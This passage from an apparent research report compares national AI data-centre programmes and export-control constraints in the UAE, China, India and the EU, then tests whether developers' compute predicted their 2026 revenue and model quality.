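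Of the four plans, the UAE's has the largest single site. In May 2025 the Emirati company G42 and its US partners began work on a 1 GW data centre in Abu Dhabi, the first phase of a 5 GW campus (U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025)). The first phase includes Stargate UAE, which G42 is building for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. The full campus could run about 6 million H100e if the 5 GW refers to IT power and all the chips are GB200s. That is more than Google, the world's largest owner, had at the end of 2025.

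Very little of the UAE-US AI campus in Abu Dhabi exists yet. In June 2026, the first phase was still due to start operating by the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi*. By December, G42's data centre company, Khazna, had finished two buildings for the first 200 MW, which is 20% of the first phase and 4% of the whole campus, and was starting to test and switch on their equipment (Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*). Khazna was also about to hand over a separate 100 MW site in Ajman, according to MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026).

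If this takes about three months, as it did at Abilene, the first 200 MW would be running around March 2027. Construction has also been slow by American standards. Khazna needed about 19 months to finish buildings for 200 MW, while Amazon's Indiana campus reached 910 MW in 25 months.

The UAE also needs US permission to import the chips. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, requires licences to export advanced AI chips to many destinations. The requirement depends on the chip, the destination, the buyer and where the buyer is headquartered. In 2025 the Biden administration issued a broader rule that would have capped chip exports to most countries, including India, the UAE and 17 of the EU's 27 members. The bureau never enforced that rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

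In July 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed the requirements for the UAE's government and for approved companies (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) lists companies that no longer need licences for AI chips, including G42, its subsidiary Core42, and American companies operating in the UAE, such as Amazon and xAI.

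*US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, explains that the rule widens a set of exceptions and that the bureau must approve each recipient by name. Some press coverage made the rule sound like free trade in chips. G42 and Core42 are the only approved Emirati companies, and their status ends on 6 April 2027 unless the bureau extends it, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*. The first 200 MW could be running only weeks before that date, and the other 96% of the campus would still need chips.

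The approval also depends on politics. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's status as a major defence partner and its support for US security interests, including a military operation. If relations worsened, the United States could withdraw the approval even if G42 had followed every rule.

War is another risk. Iranian missile and drone attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a month later Iran's armed forces named Stargate as a target. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) describes a Reuters report that the UAE now plans to spread Stargate over several smaller sites, with some parts possibly underground. Reuters relied on six unnamed sources and could not establish whether anyone had approved the plan or how it would affect cost and timing.

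The $30 billion in the article's title is about what 1 GW of whole-building capacity usually costs, so it probably covers the first phase rather than all 5 GW. Smaller protected sites would cost more per gigawatt because each needs its own power equipment, cooling and defences.

Electricity is less urgent but will matter if the project continues. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, reports that the full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand. For a 5 GW campus, that implies average national demand of about 20 GW. The first 200 MW adds only 1% to that.

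### China: domestic chips and what is left of imports

China has no single programme whose total outsiders can compare with what has been built, so analysts add up the chips that Chinese companies have obtained from each source. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the AI compute it tracked at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top US hyperscalers. That share, which had fallen over time, is a little over 1 million of the about 20 million H100e sold worldwide.

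| Source of compute | Estimate | Counted in the 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips made in 2025 | 530,000 H100e | Yes |
| Official Nvidia purchases since 2022 | 400,000 H100e | Yes |
| Older Huawei chips and AMD chips | Roughly 100,000 H100e, by subtraction | Yes |
| Licensed H200 sales | None delivered by January 2026 | Not yet |
| Capacity rented abroad | No reliable total | No |
| Unofficial imports, 2024–2025 | 300,000–1.6 million H100e | No |

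The Huawei figure relies mainly on one research firm's chip count. For Nvidia, Epoch AI uses the company's revenue from chips designed for the Chinese market and its statements about sales to China. Epoch AI also assumes that Chinese customers bought 10–20% of Nvidia's A100s before export controls began in 2022.

Epoch AI also found that, counting only official sales, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of AI compute in China during 2025, after tighter US controls stopped sales of the H20. Adding even the lowest estimate of unofficial imports would raise Nvidia's total to 700,000 H100e, above Huawei's 530,000 to 630,000. Epoch AI adds that the comparison uses the chips' rated speed, which may not match their performance in practice.

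Chinese government statistics give a similar total for mid-2025. In June that year, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology put the country's AI computing capacity at 788 exaFLOPS, or 788 billion billion operations a second, in 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 performs about 990 trillion of these operations a second, so this is equivalent to about 800,000 H100s. Subtracting half of Huawei's 2025 output from Epoch AI's year-end estimate also gives about 800,000. The match may be partly luck, because the official figure could include older and unofficially imported chips.

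### Higher and lower estimates for China

China's share can range from about 3% to 15%, depending on what an analyst counts and in which unit.

| Basis | China's share |
|---|---|
| US Commerce Department's count of Huawei chips, plus official imports | About 3% |
| Bernstein's count of Huawei chips, plus official imports | About 4.5% |
| Epoch AI's central estimate, end of 2025 | Just over 5% |
| The same, plus unofficial imports | 7–13% |
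| Europe 2031's estimate, measured in gigawatts | 11.5% |
| AI supercomputers in a public dataset, March 2025 | About 15% |

The two lowest estimates change only the figure for Huawei's 2025 output. The Commerce Department's count may be incomplete, so 3% is probably too low. Unofficial imports raise China's share without changing the world total, because they already appear in Nvidia's sales under another buyer.

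The two highest estimates in the table are less comparable with the others, because one measures electricity and the other covers only a small part of the world's capacity. The most reasonable range for the share of computing power that Chinese companies own is 5–13%.

H100e also understates how much inference China can run, because it leaves out memory speed. An H20 counts as only 0.15 H100e, but it reads its memory about 20% faster than an H100. The roughly 400,000 H20s that Nvidia sold in one quarter of 2025 count as 60,000 H100e, but together they can read memory as fast as about 480,000 H100s. So China's share of the world's inference capacity is probably higher than its share of H100e.

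Chips are the main limit on this route. Huawei's entire output for 2025 equaled less than four weeks of Nvidia's sales at their early 2025 rate. Huawei cannot easily catch up because export controls restrict its access to advanced factories and high-bandwidth memory.

China's share probably fell further in 2026 unless imports recovered. If the world bought another 22 million H100e in the first nine months, Chinese companies would have needed about 1.1 million to keep their share at 5%. That is twice what Huawei made in all of 2025.

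Licensed H200 sales could quickly increase China's official total. In January 2026 the US government began considering licence applications for chips like the H200 case by case (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026)). Nvidia received some licences but had not shipped any H200s by the end of that month, according to Epoch AI. If Nvidia delivered the more than two million H200s that Chinese buyers reportedly ordered, China's official total would roughly triple. But Chinese regulators could prevent this, since in 2025 they discouraged companies from buying Nvidia chips.

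### Capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad

Chinese companies can also use chips in other countries, which adds to what they can run but not to China's domestic capacity. Nobody has published a reliable total, because cloud companies rarely name their customers. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is one Chinese company known to rent from Oracle. A foreign site with 100 MW of IT power full of GB200s would hold about 121,000 H100e, so ten such sites would match Epoch AI's entire estimate.

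Until recently, US rules let Chinese companies rent advanced chips from foreign cloud companies, even though they already needed a licence to receive the same chips abroad. US officials confirmed the licence requirement in guidance that Mondaq summarises.

On 19 November 2026 the United States began to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires licences for chips going to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. The rule also gives chip designers in restricted countries fewer ways to have advanced chips made elsewhere. It exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use. Because the same chips can run recommendation systems or train a model, enforcing the rule will depend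 on knowing what customers run on them.

The new rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception for companies headquartered in the US, provided the exporter reports the transactions. An American tenant at the DayOne data centre in Malaysia could therefore still receive chips without a licence, but a Malaysian tenant would need one. The rule applies to shipments, so it will probably affect new capacity more than chips that Chinese companies already rent.

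### Local developers and foreign tenants

Local developers have gained most clearly in China, where the largest buyers of AI chips are domestic companies that build and sell their own models. Because chips are scarce, local users quickly take up any capacity that becomes available.

In India, subsidised GPUs have helped a small group. The government is supporting 20 Indian models, and the wider mission has produced 62 prototypes and 20 systems in use, according to ANI. The government may take a 1–2% stake in Sarvam in return for its computing subsidy, which would be worth $15 million to $30 million at the $1.5 billion valuation from Sarvam's latest funding round (Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*). But if suppliers now sell most of their spare GPU hours abroad, foreign customers could use more of the programme's capacity than Indian ones.

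American companies will probably gain most from the UAE's campus. Press reports in May 2025 described a preliminary agreement under which about a fifth of the UAE's imported chips would go to G42 and the rest to US companies. Under that split, G42 would get about 48,000 H100e from the first 200 MW, more than India's whole programme. An Emirati startup would probably still rent from G42 or an American cloud, because G42 and Core42 are the only Emirati companies approved to import chips under the July rule.

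The EU's public supercomputers serve European researchers and companies, but they are small. The gigafactories could give European users more capacity, depending on how much computing time the winning bidders reserve for them. Private investors are supposed to provide two-thirds of the money, and they will want paying customers, wherever those customers are based.

### Signs that a programme will deliver

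The best sign that planned capacity will come online is that someone will lose a lot of money if the chips never run. G42 has paid for two finished buildings in Abu Dhabi, which makes the first 200 MW more credible than any European gigafactory. That spending is weak evidence for the other 4.8 GW, because G42 could stop after the first phase and still earn money from it.

Committed customers matter nearly as much. India shows that a government can attract suppliers with low-cost subsidies and still struggle to find enough users for the chips. Its planned five-year purchase would guarantee income for the suppliers, but it would increase AI use only if developers use the GPU-hours it buys. A rise in GPU-hours used would therefore be more encouraging than another 10,000 GPUs.

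Permission to import chips should also last longer than construction. A large campus takes several years to fill, but G42's approval expires in about four months. Projects in the EU do not face this deadline. Projects that use Huawei chips avoid the US approval process but depend on Huawei's limited output.

| Route | Sign of progress | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| India | GPU-hours used grow faster than the number of GPUs | Suppliers rent most new capacity to foreign customers |
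| EU | Bidders sign chip orders and secure grid connections | Governments choose sites before private money is in place |
| UAE | The first 200 MW runs by spring 2027 and G42's approval continues | The redesign delays the next phase |
| China | Huawei's output rises or H200 deliveries begin | Chinese companies seek more capacity abroad despite the new rule |

Governments can make regional inference capacity easier to judge by publishing how many chips are installed and how many hours customers use them. If a programme reports only investment totals, GPUs "onboarded" or planned gigawatts, outsiders can't tell whether its data centres are working or empty.

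## Testing whether compute predicts which firms scale

Investors and business customers can use a count of working chips as a forecast only if developers with more chips go on to do better than those with fewer, and if the difference in chips is visible before the difference in sales. Evidence from 2026 only partly supports this. The leading developers all have a large supply of chips, but the size of that supply did not predict which of them would grow fastest.

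### Choosing a fair test

A fair test requires choosing the measure of compute, the date, the outcome and the delay between compute and outcome before looking at the results. One reasonable test compares each developer's usable compute at the end of 2025 with its revenue and model quality over the following year. Usable compute is a better measure than owned compute, which would put OpenAI and Anthropic close to zero, or committed compute, which may not arrive for years.

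Fixing these choices in advance matters because four measures of compute, three starting dates, three outcomes and three delays make 108 combinations. Even if compute had no predictive value, about five would pass a test at the usual 5% significance level.

The end-2025 ranking also came out too late to help a real forecaster. Epoch AI published its estimates for all five developers in September 2026, after Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue. In January 2026, a forecaster would have had OpenAI's own figures but much less information about its rivals.

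### OpenAI's two rising lines

There is good reason to expect compute to matter, since a developer cannot train or serve a model without chips, and new capacity takes months or years to arrange. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the hyperscalers were still not buying enough compute to meet demand, despite record capital spending of nearly $700 billion for the year.

OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, made the claim most directly in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), where she wrote that revenue "directly tracks available compute" and that more compute would have brought faster growth. The table combines her figures with Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's computing power.

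| End of year | Power | Annualised revenue | Usable compute | Revenue per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2 billion | 103,000 H100e | $19,400 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6 billion | 384,000 H100e | $15,600 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | Over $20 billion | 1,743,000 H100e | $11,500 |

On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between OpenAI's data-centre power and its revenue is 0.9999. This is weak evidence of a link, because almost any two series that grow quickly for three years will correlate. Anthropic's annualised revenue, which rose from roughly $0.1 billion to $1 billion to $9 billion over the same period, also has a correlation above 0.99 with OpenAI's power, even though OpenAI's data centres don't contribute to Anthropic's sales.

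Comparing growth rates would be a stricter test, since it removes the shared upward trend. But three year-end figures give only two growth rates, which are too few to test anything.

How closely revenue growth matches compute growth also depends on the unit used to measure compute. OpenAI's revenue grew about 10-fold in two years, while its electricity use grew 9.5-fold and its computing power grew 17-fold. Revenue therefore followed electricity use more closely than computing power, which is the opposite of what we would expect if chips simply produced revenue. OpenAI earned about 40% less per H100e at the end of 2025 than two years earlier.

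### The 2025 ranking against 2026 revenue

Google and Meta do not report revenue for their AI labs, so a revenue test can include only OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about 68% as much usable compute as OpenAI and ranked third among the five developers. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 rose 1,300% from a year earlier, to $16.28 billion, according to Kahn.

Anthropic reported annualised revenue of over $30 billion in April, when OpenAI's was about $24 billion (Neowin's *Anthropic's revenue run-rate surges to $30B, surpassing OpenAI*). *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts Anthropic's at $65 billion by the end of July and OpenAI's at over $40 billion in August.

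Anthropic's April lead over OpenAI depended on the two companies' different accounting for sales through cloud platforms. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI estimated that its own method would take about $8 billion off Anthropic's $30 billion, which would have put Anthropic slightly behind. The same proportional cut to Anthropic's July figure leaves about $48 billion, so by then Anthropic led under either method.

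Recent revenue growth would have been a better guide than compute. In February, Epoch AI extrapolated revenue growth of about 10-fold a year for Anthropic and 3.4-fold for OpenAI, which implied that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in mid-2026. The table applies those rates to year-end revenue of $9 billion for Anthropic and $20 billion for OpenAI, and compares the results with a forecast in which each company's revenue grows as fast as its compute did in 2025.

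| Forecast for the end of July 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue keeps growing at its recent rate | $41 billion | $34 billion |
| Revenue grows as fast as compute did in 2025 | $48 billion | $25 billion |
| Reported revenue | Over $40 billion | $65 billion |

Both methods badly underestimated Anthropic, but the revenue trend was closer than the compute forecast for both companies. The compute forecast also predicted that OpenAI would extend its lead in dollars, when the company was about to lose that lead.

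Funds raised would have misled a forecaster in the same way. OpenAI had raised about 50% more than Anthropic by the end of 2025. It raised another $122 billion in March 2026, while Anthropic raised $65 billion in its next round, according to Your AI Reference (2026). Fundraising and compute are not independent signals, since developers raise much of this money to pay for chips. However, Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion.

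A company's compute relative to its revenue looks like a more promising predictor of growth. At the end of 2024, Anthropic had 54% of OpenAI's compute but only about 17% of its revenue. A year later, it had 68% of OpenAI's compute and 45% of its revenue. Both times, Anthropic had more compute relative to its revenue than OpenAI did, and its revenue then grew faster than OpenAI's.

SpaceXAI shows why that rule is unreliable. At the end of 2025 it had 36% as much compute as OpenAI but less than 5% as much revenue, so under the rule it should have grown fastest. Instead, its parent company, SpaceX, rented much of its capacity to three competitors: Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI, a smaller developer that pays $150 million a month. Once Anthropic receives all the capacity it has ordered, the three deals will bring in about $4.2 billion a month, or $50 billion a year.

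SpaceX's chips therefore did predict revenue, but the revenue came from renting them to other developers. Its GPU count would have been a good guide to its cloud income but a poor guide to demand for its models.

### Compute and the quality of models

Across the industry, compute and capability have risen together. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. OpenAI's total computing power grew at a similar pace, about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025.

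The relationship is weaker between companies. In May 2026, Epoch AI regarded OpenAI and Anthropic as the top two in agentic coding, with Google DeepMind behind them and Meta trying to catch up. The three developers with the most compute were ahead of Meta, but DeepMind ranked second in compute and third in coding.

One possible reason is that all five had enough chips for a very large training run. The largest known run is the one for SpaceXAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If an H100 achieves 40% of its peak 16-bit speed, the run needs:

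5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 86,400) ≈ 14.6 million H100-days

Each using a fifth of its end-2025 compute, OpenAI could have finished a run of that size in about 42 days and SpaceXAI in about 115. OpenAI would have had more time and could have run more experiments, which help only if its researchers use them well. If the next generation needs five times as much training compute, OpenAI would need about 210 days and SpaceXAI about 575 with the same share of those fleets. OpenAI's advantage would grow, and a developer that stopped adding chips would soon fall behind.

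Grok 4's training run may not be the largest any developer has completed. Epoch AI has little data on the training of closed models since early 2025, so it is hard to relate developers' compute to their results.

Meta is the clearest case of a developer whose success has lagged behind its compute. At the end of 2024 its AI laboratory had about 248,000 H100e, slightly more than Anthropic or SpaceXAI, and Meta had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for its next models. It trained the largest of them, Llama 4 Behemoth, on 32,000 H100s but never released it. In 2025 Meta spent $15 billion on a deal that brought in the chief executive of the data company Scale AI, and it also ran a wider hiring campaign. This suggests its managers thought they lacked people more than chips. Meta's first consumer AI agent, Muse, did not launch until September 2026, according to The Information.

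Chinese developers are closer to the frontier than you would expect from their compute. If China's six leading AI firms had equally split the roughly 1 million H100e that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, each would have had about 170,000, a seventh of Anthropic's total and a tenth of OpenAI's. Training compute grows fivefold a year, so gaps of that size correspond to delays of about 14 to 17 months.

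The measured delay is shorter. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity tasks, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, performs as well as the best closed models did 6–7 months earlier. Cybersecurity is only one skill, and Chinese developers also use rented and smuggled chips that the ownership figure leaves out. But more efficient training, or learning from competitors' published methods and models, probably explains part of the difference.

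Compute is a better guide to these firms' revenue. The six companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But restrictions on selling abroad or lower prices in China could explain this gap as well as a shortage of chips could.

### What a ranking of five can prove

A common way to compare two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation. If *d* is the difference between a company's two ranks and *n* is the number of companies, then:

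correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

The result is 1 if the rankings match perfectly and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Five companies can be ranked in 120 ways, so the chance of a perfect match by luck is 1 in 120. A two-sided test also counts a perfect reversal, which raises the probability to 1.7%.

Swapping two neighbouring firms in one ranking lowers the correlation to 0.9. Ten of the 120 possible orders are at least that close to a perfect match or a perfect reversal, so the probability of a result this strong by chance rises to 8.3%. With five firms, only a perfect match or reversal passes a two-sided test at the 5% level. The revenue comparison covers three firms, which can be ranked in six orders, so even a perfect match would have a probability of one in three under the same test.

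The compute ranking is uncertain. Even if compute completely determined success, the estimated ranking would match the results only if Epoch AI had placed all five developers correctly. Multiplying the rough chances that each neighbouring pair is in the right order (60%, 80%, 70% and 90%) gives about 30%. The true chance is lower because the three middle developers each belong to two pairs. A failed match is therefore weak evidence that compute doesn't matter, just as OpenAI's matching lines are weak evidence that it does.

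More companies would help, but a correlation of 0.6 would still need about 12 of them to pass the test. Adding years helps less than it seems, because a company that does well one year often does well the next for the same reasons.

### When demand comes first

Compute can also follow revenue, because a developer with more customers needs more chips and has more money to buy them. You and Bye describe a loop in which better AI brings revenue, revenue pays for compute, and compute improves the AI. Friar herself wrote in her post that capacity sometimes leads usage and sometimes follows it, and that OpenAI commits money in stages as it sees demand.

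Anthropic's compute purchases in spring 2026 mostly followed demand. It signed its April contracts after its revenue had more than tripled. It announced that growth alongside a new compute deal and said the number of customers spending over $1 million a year had doubled to more than 1,000 in under two months (Asianet Newsable). The Information reports that demand for its coding and office tools surprised the company, which "scrambled" to find capacity. In May, Dario Amodei said rapid growth had greatly increased Anthropic's need for computing power, according to a New York Times article that Parekh quotes.

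Anthropic's quarterly accounts fit this order. The table uses revenue from Kahn, Forlini and Nolan, and compute expense from Forlini and Sacra.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure expense | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
| April–June | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.10 |
| July–September | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.70 |

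Revenue growth peaked at about 144% in the second quarter, one quarter before growth in compute spending peaked at 77%. An investor who treated the jump in compute spending as a buy signal would have bought just as revenue growth slowed to 47%. But part of the jump came from higher prices, because $5.0 billion of that quarter's bill went on short-term compute, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

The Colossus 1 rental offers a rough natural experiment, because it gave Anthropic about 280,000 H100e at short notice in May 2026. If a lack of chips had been the main limit on Anthropic's sales, the new capacity should have sped up its growth. Instead, growth in annualised revenue slowed from about 49% a month in the first quarter to about 18% a month in June and July. Growth might have slowed even more without the extra chips, so this doesn't rule out a shortage.

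Other contracts came before the demand. Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in American computing infrastructure in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI found that investors arranged much of the debt for this investment in early 2026, before revenue jumped. An analyst who treated the announcement as a sign of coming growth would have been right.

However, these contracts cannot have caused the jump, since most of the chips and buildings were not yet in service. Lenders expected to pay out about $24 billion of the $34.5 billion for TPUs by the summer of 2027. At most, the contracts showed that Anthropic and its lenders expected growth, which could be useful to an outsider but does not show that more chips produce more revenue.

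The type of contract therefore affects what the contract can predict. Renting finished data centres tends to follow demand and adds capacity within weeks, while a contract for new buildings may come before demand but adds capacity only a year or more later. Combining the two types in one total hides both relationships.

### Efficiency, research and people

Revenue growth has two parts, and compute tracking measures only one of them:

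growth in revenue = growth in compute × growth in revenue per unit of compute

The table separates the two. The last row uses spending on compute because there is no estimate of Anthropic's chips for late 2026.

| Company and period | Revenue | Compute | Revenue per unit of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, during 2024 | 3.0-fold | 3.7-fold | 0.8-fold |
| OpenAI, during 2025 | 3.3-fold | 4.5-fold | 0.7-fold |
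| Anthropic, during 2025 | 9-fold | 5.7-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Anthropic, first nine months of 2026 against 2025 | 13-fold | 4.3-fold | 3.0-fold |

OpenAI added compute faster than revenue, and Anthropic did the reverse. Anthropic overtook OpenAI mainly because it earned more from each unit of compute, which chip counts could not have shown. Anthropic's cost of serving customers rose 135% in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn, while revenue rose 14-fold, so each dollar of that cost brought in about six times as much revenue as a year earlier.

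Better models and software can produce that kind of change without new chips. Friar (2026) reported in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* that an OpenAI model set a new high on a coding index with 54% fewer output tokens than another leading model. If every token takes the same amount of compute, a developer could complete about 2.2 times as many tasks on the same chips. OpenAI chose this comparison, so the result may not apply to most work.

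Falling prices have the opposite effect. Epoch AI found that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. A company whose revenue triples while its prices fall that fast would be selling 39 times as much AI. OpenAI's compute grew only about fourfold a year, so most of that increase would have to come from efficiency. The real increase is probably smaller than 39-fold because customers often switch to newer, more expensive models. At Anthropic, price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, according to Nolan. Without them, revenue would have grown about 52% instead of 47%.

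How two companies divide their compute between research and serving customers can change which one appears to earn more per chip. At the end of 2025, OpenAI earned about $11,500 a year per H100e and Anthropic about $7,600. But OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve customers, while Anthropic used around 27%, if its 2026 split also applied then. Counting only the compute that served customers, OpenAI earned about $23,000 per H100e and Anthropic about $28,000. Using OpenAI's accounting for both companies would put OpenAI ahead again.

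Research compute should affect capability only after a delay, so a test of whether compute predicts model quality needs a longer lag than a test of whether it predicts revenue. The model-quality test also requires data on how much compute each developer gives to research, which companies seldom disclose. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers track how they divide their compute and that governments collect the figures confidentially. It also suggests that outside groups estimate the split from public sources.

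The number of users measures success even less directly. OpenAI serves about a billion people, many of whom pay nothing. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use. So a developer with far fewer users than a competitor can still earn more from less compute.

The quality of a company's staff and models affects its revenue and its ability to raise money for chips. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to customers' preference for competing models, and expects growth to recover. Anthropic spent more on compute in that quarter than ever before.

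### How accurate forecasts have been

Forecasters have a good record on near-term spending, but few published forecasts have reached their target date.

| Forecast | Made | Predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' capital spending, first quarter of 2026 | February 2026 | $155.1 billion | $156.1 billion |
| Anthropic's compute spending, second quarter of 2026 | By May 2026 | About $6 billion | $5.6 billion |
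| Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in revenue | February 2026 | Mid-2026 | April as reported, by July on OpenAI's accounting |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's power, end of 2026 | By May 2026 | 5–6 GW each | Not yet known |

Epoch AI made the first forecast, which was off by only 0.6%. Assuming that spending would stay at the previous quarter's $140.6 billion would have given a forecast 10% too low. Applying the hyperscalers' usual growth of 70% a year would have given about $160.5 billion, or 2.8% too high. Epoch AI did better than both, although the quarter was already under way and companies give investors guidance about their spending.

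The Anthropic spending figure came from press reports of the company's own plans, so it is a better test of Anthropic's budgeting than of any outside method. Counting chips is harder than predicting budgets. For example, Epoch AI's January estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips was 79% higher than its revised figure.

These results show that analysts can forecast spending a few months ahead, but not that compute predicts which company will succeed. To test that, forecasters would need to publish predictions of revenue or model quality made with and without compute as an input, then compare the errors.

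### What each measure predicts

The table gives a judgement for each outcome and names the simpler predictor that a compute measure has to beat.

| Outcome | How far ahead | Best compute measure | How well it predicts | Simpler predictor to beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's future capacity | 6–18 months | Firm contracts and visible construction | Well, after allowing for delays | Recent growth in its compute |
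| Compute costs and profit margin | 1–2 quarters | Demand compared with long-term capacity | Fairly well, from one case | Last quarter's margin |
| Being among the leading model developers | About a year | Usable compute | Weakly | Quality of its current models |
| Order among the leading developers | About a year | Usable compute | Not shown | Quality of its current models |
| Revenue growth | 6–12 months | Growth in usable compute | Worse than the simpler predictor in 2026 | Recent revenue growth |
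| Number of users | About a year | Compute used for customers | Sets a limit, little more | Current number of users |

Anthropic's reliance on short-term compute helped cut its adjusted operating margin from 19% to 15% in the third quarter. If that compute cost twice the long-term price, the extra cost was about $2.5 billion, over four times the quarter's operating loss of $567 million. The quarter also included $2 billion of charges for a donation programme, which also contributed to the loss. Even so, an analyst who had compared Anthropic's contracts with its sales in June could have expected margins to fall.

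Low compute may be a better predictor of which firms fail to scale than high compute is of which firms succeed. You and Bye put every dedicated model developer except OpenAI and Anthropic below $1 billion in annualised revenue at their latest count, including Mistral and the Chinese laboratories. None had passed that level with only a small supply of chips, while SpaceXAI had a large supply and still earned little from its models. This fits the idea that compute is necessary but not sufficient for scaling, although a lack of customers could also explain why the smaller firms have few chips.

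This applies only to companies that train their own frontier models. A company that builds on other developers' models can grow quickly without many chips of its own, as long as those developers have enough capacity to serve it. Cognition, which sells AI coding tools, had annualised revenue of around $900 million in September 2026, according to The Information.
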